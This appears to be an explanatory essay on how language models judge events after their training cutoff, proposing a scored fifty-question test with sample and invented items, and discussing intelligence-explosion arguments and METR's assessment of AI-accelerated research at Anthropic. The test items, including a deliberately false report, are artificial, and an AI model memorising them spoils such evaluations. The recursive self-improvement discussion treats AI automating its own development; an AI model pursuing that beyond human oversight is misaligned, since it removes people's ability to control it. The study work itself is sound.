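> The test isn't saturated by the fairest comparison, which is ARC Prize's Standard harness. As of 15 September 2026, the best score I found there is 62.7%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that Astra saturates the test, which fits its second score of 99.9%, but Astra got that score with software that other developers couldn't use. Both scores are from early September, and ARC Prize's leaderboard will show any newer ones.

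The answer states the claim and who made it, so a reader who has seen the 99.9% headline can understand the disagreement. The answer also goes out of date. By December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same question would need a new search.

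## Testing whether a model judges the present correctly

A model can be accurate about the past and still wrong about the present, for example by giving an old benchmark record as the current one. A test that only finds the model's knowledge cutoff would miss this mistake. A test of judgement checks whether the model allows for results newer than its cutoff, takes true reports of them seriously and doesn't accept false ones.

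The closest published test is about Vietnamese addresses. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) gave 67 models old addresses and asked which province each place is in. At least 20 of the models knew about the reform, meaning they named the right new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 still answered from the old map, giving only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised that share to as much as 100%.

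The newest Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, did better. Without any hint, they gave only the new province about half the time, compared with at most 10% of the time for the seven earlier Claude models that knew about the reform.

### Fifty questions under three conditions

A similar test for AI needs four groups of questions. These examples are for a model trained on data up to January 2026 and tested on 1 December.

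| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled results from before the cutoff | 20 | "What did Claude Sonnet 4.5 score on SWE-bench Verified at its release?" |
| Records broken since the cutoff | 10 | "What is the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4?" |
| Real reports from after the cutoff | 10 | "GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Should my talk mention it?" |
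| Invented reports | 10 | "Claude Opus 5 scored 81.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Should my talk mention it?" |

The score in the last example is false. Opus 5 scored about 30%.

The tester should first use multiple-choice questions to check that the model knows the settled results. The tester then asks each of the 50 questions in a new conversation under three conditions: with no date, with today's date, and with today's date and a search tool.

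The "no date" condition may still contain a date, because some chat templates and commercial services add one. If a model can name the exact day, its results in this condition don't show how it behaves without a date.

The date in the system prompt can also change scores on questions that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models such questions with different dates from 2024. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school mathematics, and no date was consistently better. A tester should therefore use one date throughout, report it, and ignore small differences between conditions.

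The position of the date also matters. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt and turned reasoning off. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. If a date in the system prompt has no effect, it's worth trying the date in the question before concluding that the model can't use it.

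### Scoring the answers

The table shows how to grade answers when the model has no search tool.

| Group | Earns a point | Understating | Overstating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled results | The right result | "I can't know that." | "That launch score has changed since." |
| Broken records | The last known result, its date, and a warning that newer systems have probably beaten it | The old result presented as current | A result above the true one |
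| Real reports | Accepting the report, or treating it as possible and suggesting a check | Denying it | Adding to it, for example by calling the test solved |
| Invented reports | Rejecting the report, or treating it as possible and suggesting a check | – | Accepting it as fact |

A correct answer scores one point, as does a properly uncertain answer, which combines old knowledge with a suitable warning. An understatement or overstatement loses one point. When the question is about a record, a reply that says only "things may have changed" scores zero because it gives no result or date.

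The standard is higher when the model can search. It has to find the current record and confirm the real reports, and remaining uncertain about either counts as understating. For an invented report, the answer should state that the model found no support or that the published score is different.

The group sizes prevent a model from scoring well by giving the same reply to every item. Without search, a model that responds "I can't confirm that" to everything loses 20 points on the settled results, gets nothing for the records and gains 20 on the reports, for a total of zero. Accepting every report gains ten points on the real ones and loses ten on the invented ones, and denying every report does the reverse.

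Some answers will give both the old and the new result. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 72% of its answers about Vietnam when the question included a date, usually naming the old province first and the new one last. The tester needs a rule for such answers before grading starts, and a sensible one is to grade the result that the answer presents as current.

### Three invented models

All the models and scores in this table are invented. Each score is the number of points gained minus the number lost.

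| Model and condition | Settled (of 20) | Records (of 10) | Real reports (of 10) | Invented reports (of 10) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no date | 18 | −8 | −6 | 10 | 14 |
| A, date | 18 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 42 |
| A, date and search | 18 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 44 |
| B, no date | 18 | −10 | −8 | 10 | 10 |
| B, date | 18 | −8 | −8 | 10 | 12 |
| B, date and search | 18 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 44 |
| C, no date | 18 | −6 | −4 | 8 | 16 |
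| C, date | 6 | 2 | 10 | −8 | 10 |
| C, date and search | 10 | 8 | 10 | −4 | 24 |

Model A improves when given only the date. Its answers still lack the new records, but they now describe the old ones as out of date and no longer deny true reports. An operator could use it without search for questions where an outdated answer is good enough.

Giving Model B the date hardly changes its answers. It probably writes "as of December 2026" and then gives a result from 2025. It did well only with search results, so it needs search, and its operator should also check how it handles requests that don't prompt it to search.

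Model C overcorrects when it is given the date. It accepts nearly every report, true or false, and claims that some settled results have changed. If the test had not included invented reports, the model's score would have risen from 8 to 18 with the date, and the tester would have recorded the overcorrection as an improvement.

Real models overcorrect too. Phan and Nguyen used places in Vietnam that stayed in the same province after the reform as a control. When the question included a date or mentioned the reform, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 sometimes put these places in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy fell by 18 to 21 percentage points.

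A question's wording can also reveal the answer. MiniMax-M3 didn't meet the standard for knowing about the reform, but when the question mentioned the reform, it named the right new province 43% of the time, up from 0%. It was probably guessing which neighbour a province had merged with. Questions about records therefore shouldn't imply that the records have been broken.

If the invented reports sound more dramatic than the real ones, a model can reject them on style. Paleka and colleagues found a similar problem in one news-based forecasting benchmark, where even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly because the questions contained shortcuts. The safest way to write an invented report is to change a single score or name in a real one.

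Fifty questions can reveal only large differences. Phan and Nguyen calculated that with sets of 80 addresses they could detect differences of about 20 percentage points or more, and the groups here are much smaller. Model B's two-point gain from the date could easily be chance, but Model A's 28-point gain is much harder to explain by chance.

### Why a model can't pretend that it is earlier

A new model is hard to test because few results have appeared since its cutoff. Telling it that its knowledge ends in, say, 2023 and then asking about later results doesn't solve this, because the instruction doesn't remove what the model learned about later years.

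Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with forecasting questions. They measured errors with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

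The team gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 were resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 2023. If they had managed it, they should have found both sets about equally hard, as human forecasters did:

| Average Brier score | Resolved before the cutoffs | Resolved after the cutoffs |
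|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Human forecasters | 0.232 | 0.243 |

The human scores matter because a Brier score also depends on how predictable the questions are. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who correctly gives 5% to events that happen 5% of the time will average 0.0475 without any special skill. The human forecasts were made in the first two weeks of each question, before the outcomes were known, and their scores show that the older questions were barely easier. The models' advantage on those questions therefore came mostly from having seen the answers in training.

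The table probably makes the instruction look less effective than it was. It labels 0.11 as the score with the instruction, but the paper's opening diagram gives 0.11 without the instruction and 0.13 with it. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the instruction closed 48% of the gap, leaving 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models, roughly half the gap in the table. A gap of that size would still ruin a test of what a model does when it doesn't know something.

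A comparison of two models supports the same conclusion. On questions resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data did not, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both models.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem. Sometimes the leak is obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, listed the parliaments that had already ratified, and answered 100%. But 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning contained no forbidden information, and those models still had the larger gap.

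Pretending works better when the question asks directly about the thing to be forgotten. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended in an earlier year. According to *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, the average success rates were:

| What the model had to forget | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Who the US president is | 82.5% |
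| A newer meaning of a word | "TikTok" as an app | 70.0% |
| The cause of a later event | The pandemic that delayed the Tokyo Olympics | 19.2% |

In the last example, a model with knowledge only up to 2018 should expect the Olympics in 2020. Models tended to answer 2021, although the question didn't mention the pandemic. Another question asked models to predict Nvidia's 2023 share price as if it were 2021. The right answer was gradual growth, because the AI boom that raised the price hadn't begun. Answers to questions about AI progress often depend on unmentioned events like these, so such questions are poorly suited to tests that ask a model to pretend its knowledge ends earlier.

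Reasoning models did much better on the third group, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 70% of the time. This result seems to contradict Li and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Gao and colleagues offered two answers and counted a success when the model switched to the older one. A model can identify the answer the tester wants and still give suspiciously accurate probabilities.

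Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their pretend cutoff before answering. On a stricter version of the hidden-cause questions, this raised GPT-4o's success from 50.5% to 64.6%, while "Let's think step by step" lowered it to 25.1%. In a separate test, Llama 3.3 70B had to deny historical events it could otherwise recall, and it still failed about one time in ten with the best prompt.

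A real gap between the model's cutoff and the test date avoids these problems. The tester can wait until enough new results have come out, or test an older model that the developer still offers. However, an older model's score doesn't necessarily apply to its successor, as the Claude results on Vietnam show.

### Leaks through cutoffs, prompts and search

A model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff, and accepting a true report of one of them would show memory rather than judgement. Paleka and colleagues describe a possible case in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally denied knowing of later events. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They couldn't confirm that it had learned of the meeting in training, because newspapers in October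 had discussed the possibility and the model might have guessed the date. They suggest testing only with events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

Paleka and colleagues also warn that system prompts can leak recent facts, such as the 2025 presidential inauguration in Claude's prompts. Testers can avoid most of these leaks by using the API with a system prompt they wrote themselves.

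Rerunning an old question set with search limited to pages from the original test date can still expose the model to later information. Live search doesn't have this problem, because it is meant to find today's results. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page gave away the answer. Often the site had updated an old page, or a sidebar linked to newer articles. Pages with strong leaks improved a model's average Brier score from 0.24 to about 0.11.

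Stricter filtering can remove most of these leaks. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) sets the date limit outside the tested model's control and uses a second model to check every search result before the tested model sees it. An audit found leaks in 1.37% of the remaining results.

### Renewing the questions and dating the answer key

The tester needs to replace the questions about records and reports whenever they move to a model with a later cutoff, because the new model may have learned the answers. Developers now release models often enough that this will probably mean a new set about every quarter, though the settled questions can last longer. Keeping the questions offline also helps keep them out of training data.

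Testers need to check the answers to the record questions on the day of each test. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) provides 4,031 questions labelled by how often their answers change. Testers could label AI questions the same way and check the fastest-changing answers first.

Outdated answer keys are a common problem. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks from 2017 to 2023. By 19 July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers were out of date. On 17% to 24% of these questions, GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but was scored wrong against the old key. These shares are approximate because the team's automated lookups were right only about 90% of the time.

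In this test, an old key would reverse the grades. Suppose it gives GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's newest Astra model, which was true in September 2026. In December, a model that searches and answers "GPT-6.2 Astra" would lose a point for overstating, and a model that repeats the September answer would gain one. Each entry should therefore include the date of the last check, along with the previous answer, so that the grader can recognise an outdated reply:

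> Question: What is OpenAI's newest Astra model?
> Answer: GPT-6.2 Astra, checked on 1 December 2026.
> Outdated answer: GPT-6 Astra.

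## What an intelligence explosion would change

A model can reliably project an old trend forward only if the trend has held. In an intelligence explosion it would not, because AI systems would take over AI research and produce better AI systems, with each improvement arriving sooner than the last. An estimate that assumed a constant doubling time would be too low, and the error would grow with the time since the model's knowledge cutoff.

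The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

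His argument doesn't establish how fast progress would be. Each machine might be able to design a better successor but take longer to do so than the one before, which would slow progress. The modern version is directly about speed, and it requires only AI systems that can do AI research, whatever their other abilities.

### When one improvement pays for the next

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe two opposing forces. Better AI systems supply more research labour, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Eth and Davidson hold the amount of hardware fixed to see whether better software alone could keep the process going.

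In one toy model, an AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. The same hardware can then run two systems, and four after the next doubling. The pace of later doublings depends on how many papers each one takes.

| Doubling | Systems at work | Papers needed if progress accelerates | Months | Papers needed if progress slows | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
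| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 18 | 4.5 |

Progress accelerates if each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the last while the labour doubles, because each doubling then takes 75% as long as the one before. If the work triples instead, each doubling takes 50% longer.

To judge which case is more realistic, Eth and Davidson estimate the returns to software R&D, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If this number is above one, progress accelerates once AI does all the research. Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition estimates it at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve one kind of logic problem. These analyses leave out some kinds of improvement, so Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1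 and 4.

All of these figures come from years in which researchers also had more and more computing power for experiments, so the added hardware may partly explain them. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

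That reply may not be enough. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a later Forethought paper, allows that software might improve only half as fast if the computing power for training stopped growing. That would halve the returns, so the image recognition figure would drop from 1.4 to 0.7 and each doubling would take 35% longer than the last. Since a single assumption can change whether these numbers imply that progress speeds up or slows down, I find it hard to call an explosion likely or unlikely based on them.

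Even if progress were slowing, it could look fast from outside. Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year if returns were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month.

### Data as a brake

The later Forethought paper examines whether a shortage of training data would stop the process. Companies now improve their data partly by paying experts to record how they work and by having models rebuild software that people wrote. Once AI systems are better than the experts, that supply runs out, and the systems have to create better examples than any that exist.

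The other problem is what the paper calls a "paradigm tax". Current models learned about the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, and would have learned far less from the original Transformer paper alone. If an AI system invents a technique of similar importance, nobody will have written such material about it, and the system's successors may be worse at using the new technique than the old one. They could generate their own tutorials, but that takes time and computing power.

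Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an explosion without preventing it. Each step might take 50% longer, but if the slowdown is about the same at every step, each one is still shorter than the one before. The author would be surprised if data made the whole process take more than twice as long. The argument has no measurements to support the claim that the slowdown stays the same. The author is also less confident about the earlier stage, in which AI first has to match human researchers, and accepts that a lack of data could delay it significantly.

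### How much a fixed gap would hide

Suppose the first doubling after a model's last known result takes T months, and each later doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. Then n doublings take

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1) = T(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

Setting this equal to a gap of L months and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − L(1 − r)/T) / ln r

and the growth factor is 2^n, as before. With T = 4, r = 0.9 and L = 12, the expression in brackets is 0.7, so n is about 3.4 and the factor is about 10. Constant doubling would give 8.

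| Gap | Constant, T = 4 | Accelerating, T = 4, r = 0.9 | Accelerating, T = 6, r = 0.9 | Slowing, T = 4, r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| 24 months | 64 | 415 | 29 | 31 |
| 36 months | 512 | 3.8 million | 415 | 106 |

Nobody has measured r, so its value is an assumption. Eth and Davidson's returns can be converted into r, though their paper uses the letter r for the returns themselves. Returns of about 1.2 correspond to r = 0.9, and their range of 1 to 4 corresponds to r from 1 down to about 0.6. But these figures describe software research that AI has fully automated, which is not the situation in 2026.

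For gaps of up to a year, r hardly matters. Changing it moves the one-year factor only between 8 and 10, while METR's different doubling times give factors from 3.6 to 17. At two years, the choice of r starts to have the largest effect. The column with T = 6 shows what happens if data shortages make every step 50% longer, as in Forethought's example. The 24-month factor drops from 415 to 29, less than constant four-month doubling would give.

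The formula predicts infinitely many doublings when L reaches T/(1 − r), which is 40 months in the second column, and gives no answer for larger L. The 3.8 million is already a sign that the formula is breaking down. Progress would slow before that point because experiments and training runs take time and a fixed amount of hardware can do only a limited amount of computation, so a language model should not multiply an old result by a number that large.

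### Results that appear before the text about them

Faster progress would also change what a model can learn about the field. People have time to write comparisons and tutorials about a record that stands for a year, but if it lasts three weeks, they may move on before most of the articles are finished. A model trained on this text would have a lot of material about the slow years and very little about the fast ones, even for results well before its cutoff.

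Some results exist before any public text describes them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A search on 5 October could not have found them. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

Anthropic had unreleased systems too. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. Researchers at the company could use them while the public still had weaker ones.

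An answer about "the best AI" needs to specify the best public system or the best published result, which is a lower limit on what laboratories can do. That isn't a reason for a model to guess at the rest, since rumours about secret systems are very hard to check.

AI systems that do research could waste work because they don't know about recent results. An agent whose training data ends in January 2026 might start on an open problem that September. If the proof is in OpenAI's unpublished collection, the agent can only rediscover it. An agent starting in November could find the published proof, but only if it searches first. More commonly, an agent might design a training method that beats the best one in its training data, then report a record that somebody else has already beaten.

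### What would keep the gap small

However, if AI speeds up the training and testing of new models, their cutoffs can be more recent. A five-month gap between cutoff and release covers 1.25 doublings when the doubling time is four months. If the doubling time falls to two months, developers would have to shorten the gap to two and a half months to keep models equally up to date. They may be able to shorten training this much but not safety tests, which can take longer as systems become more capable. They also don't control how long customers keep using an old model.

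Search helps a model learn about anything public. Inside a laboratory, an agent can also read internal documents, such as logs of failed experiments and drafts of papers. The AI systems that do the research may therefore be much better informed than the same model in a public chatbot, even when their weights are just as old.

With continual learning, a model would update its weights while people use it, so its cutoff would keep advancing. Developers would first have to solve catastrophic forgetting, and they would have to keep testing the model as it changed. An intelligence explosion might produce a method that prevents forgetting, but that method would not help people who use older models.

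### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Anthropic has published the most about this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI) "is starting to happen across the industry".

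The share of work done by AI does not measure speed, however, because a company can hand over a quarter of its tasks and become no faster if the other three quarters determine how long the work takes. The amount of code is also an imperfect measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, rather than increasing eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose.

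The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends on what goes into it:

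| Acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Models from other developers included |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic's earlier figure, from its system card for Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 times | Anthropic's benchmark index, with newer unreleased models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.3 to 3 times | METR's overall range |

The 1.7 figure and the overall range come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Most of that contribution comes from AI helping human researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions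 to training on its own.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for thinking that AI was responsible. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argues that the details would help other developers go faster. METR notes that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks with clear answers, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

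### A threshold of two

Anthropic was more cautious, at least in its public reports. Its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In its public risk report of August, the company said AI had sped up progress considerably but had not doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a factor just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

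METR's reviewers agree in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but think those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

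Cotra also explains why doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. If better methods and more computing power contributed equally to progress before, and only the methods speed up, they have to improve about three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times for methods, which requires four to nine times as much labour, and raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner.

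In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about 12 times. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and Cotra's figure would change a lot with different assumptions.

### The case that nothing has exploded

People inside the industry have criticised the methods and conclusions of these studies. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, mentions two sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Between them, they object that the redactions leave METR's report without enough empirical support, and that spending on computing power is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. METR's finding about training compute partly answers the second objection, but readers have to take it on trust.

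Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) makes a broader sceptical case. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with an explosion. OpenAI's later figures weaken that point because they show agents completing a growing share of its research tasks, but they don't show that research as a whole has sped up.

Agents also have trouble with research that has no fixed answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. These runs cover only two papers, and stronger models have come out since, but the results fit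 METR's view of AI as a capable assistant that can't yet direct the work.

Even if METR is right about the factor of two, that is evidence of only one increase in speed, and an intelligence explosion requires the speed to keep rising. In the formula, METR found a smaller T, while the argument for an explosion depends on r staying below 1. Cotra's point about easy ideas implies that AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace, so if the pace stayed at double for another year, AI's contribution would be growing. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but says it isn't confident about this.

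One increase can still matter more to an old model than gentle compounding. Suppose a model learned a doubling time of four months and the pace doubled just after its cutoff. A 12-month gap then hides a factor of 64, compared with 10 for r = 0.9. At METR's lower figure of 1.4 times, it hides about 18. (This assumes that a faster rise in the index shortens the doubling time in proportion.)

The older, slower trend may still be the better guide for questions about products that people can use, but it is probably too low for questions about what laboratories have internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and is otherwise unchanged. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. This fits Epoch AI's data, in which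 the best score rises by a steady 14 points a year.

### Warnings and forecasts since September

On 28 September, well-known researchers published a warning about rapid AI self-improvement. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, described it as a statement that the world isn't ready. The magazine Exame reported that the paper has more than 20 authors and cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The paper suggests that experts take the possibility seriously, but an extrapolation to 2028 can't show that an explosion has started.

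METR's report then led several forecasters to expect an intelligence explosion sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes new estimates from the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano. thezvi puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. By 24 November the subject had reached general news, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) quoted a researcher at the think tank RAND saying that now is the time to prepare.

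therandomarchivist writes in *2027*, a little-known newsletter, that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement in November, and that Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke of getting onto a self-improvement "treadmill". Before relying on either claim, readers should look for OpenAI's system card or a recording of Brin.

### "Assume an intelligence explosion" as an instruction

An operator might put this into a system prompt with a line such as "An intelligence explosion is under way, so assume that AI is far beyond what you know." This would probably correct a model that treats its training data as current. It explains why the past few years are a poor guide, and it may lead the model to check hidden assumptions, for example in a five-year staffing plan.

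The plainer alternative is "The field has moved since your cutoff; check." No published experiment seems to compare the two, so the answers in this table are invented predictions.

| Question | With "an intelligence explosion is under way" | With "the field has moved; check" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best score on this benchmark? | "Almost certainly close to 100% by now." | "The latest score I found is 62%, from September." |
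| Can AI run a research project without people? | "Yes, given how fast AI is improving." | "In a July test, the agents did the engineering, but the authors rejected the results." |
| Is a five-year staffing plan still useful? | "No, nobody can plan beyond a few months." | "Yes, but review the parts that depend on AI every few months." |

The first instruction states as fact something researchers still dispute, and it replaces one unsupported belief with another. Suppose a model would normally give a 1% chance to the claim that an AI has designed its successor without human help, and the instruction raises this to 30%. The model then finds an anonymous post that is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Without the instruction, the post would have raised the probability from 1% to 3%, but now it raises it from 30% to 56%, so a single anonymous post is enough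 for the model to judge the claim more likely than not.

Secrecy makes this worse. If a search finds nothing, a model that believes in an intelligence explosion can reason that the laboratories must be hiding the result, and then no failed search counts against the claim. The claim's wording also sounds like science fiction, which could be a problem for a model such as Gemini 3, whose reasoning treated ordinary news from 2026 as a hypothetical scenario.

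The plainer instruction is true for any model in public use and stays true if progress slows down. Its weakness is that it gives no idea of the size of the change, so a model without search may add "this may have changed" and continue as before. An operator can fix that without claiming an explosion:

> AI has advanced a long way since your training data ended, and it may have advanced faster than the trends in that data suggest. Look up anything that depends on what AI can do now. If you can't, give the most recent result you know and its date. Researchers disagree about whether AI is speeding up its own development, so say who measured what, and when. Fast progress in general is not evidence that a particular claim about AI is true.

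An operator can compare the wordings by running the same fifty-question test with each. The invented reports matter most here, and a few should be about AI improving itself, because those are the claims a model is most likely to accept under the stronger wording.
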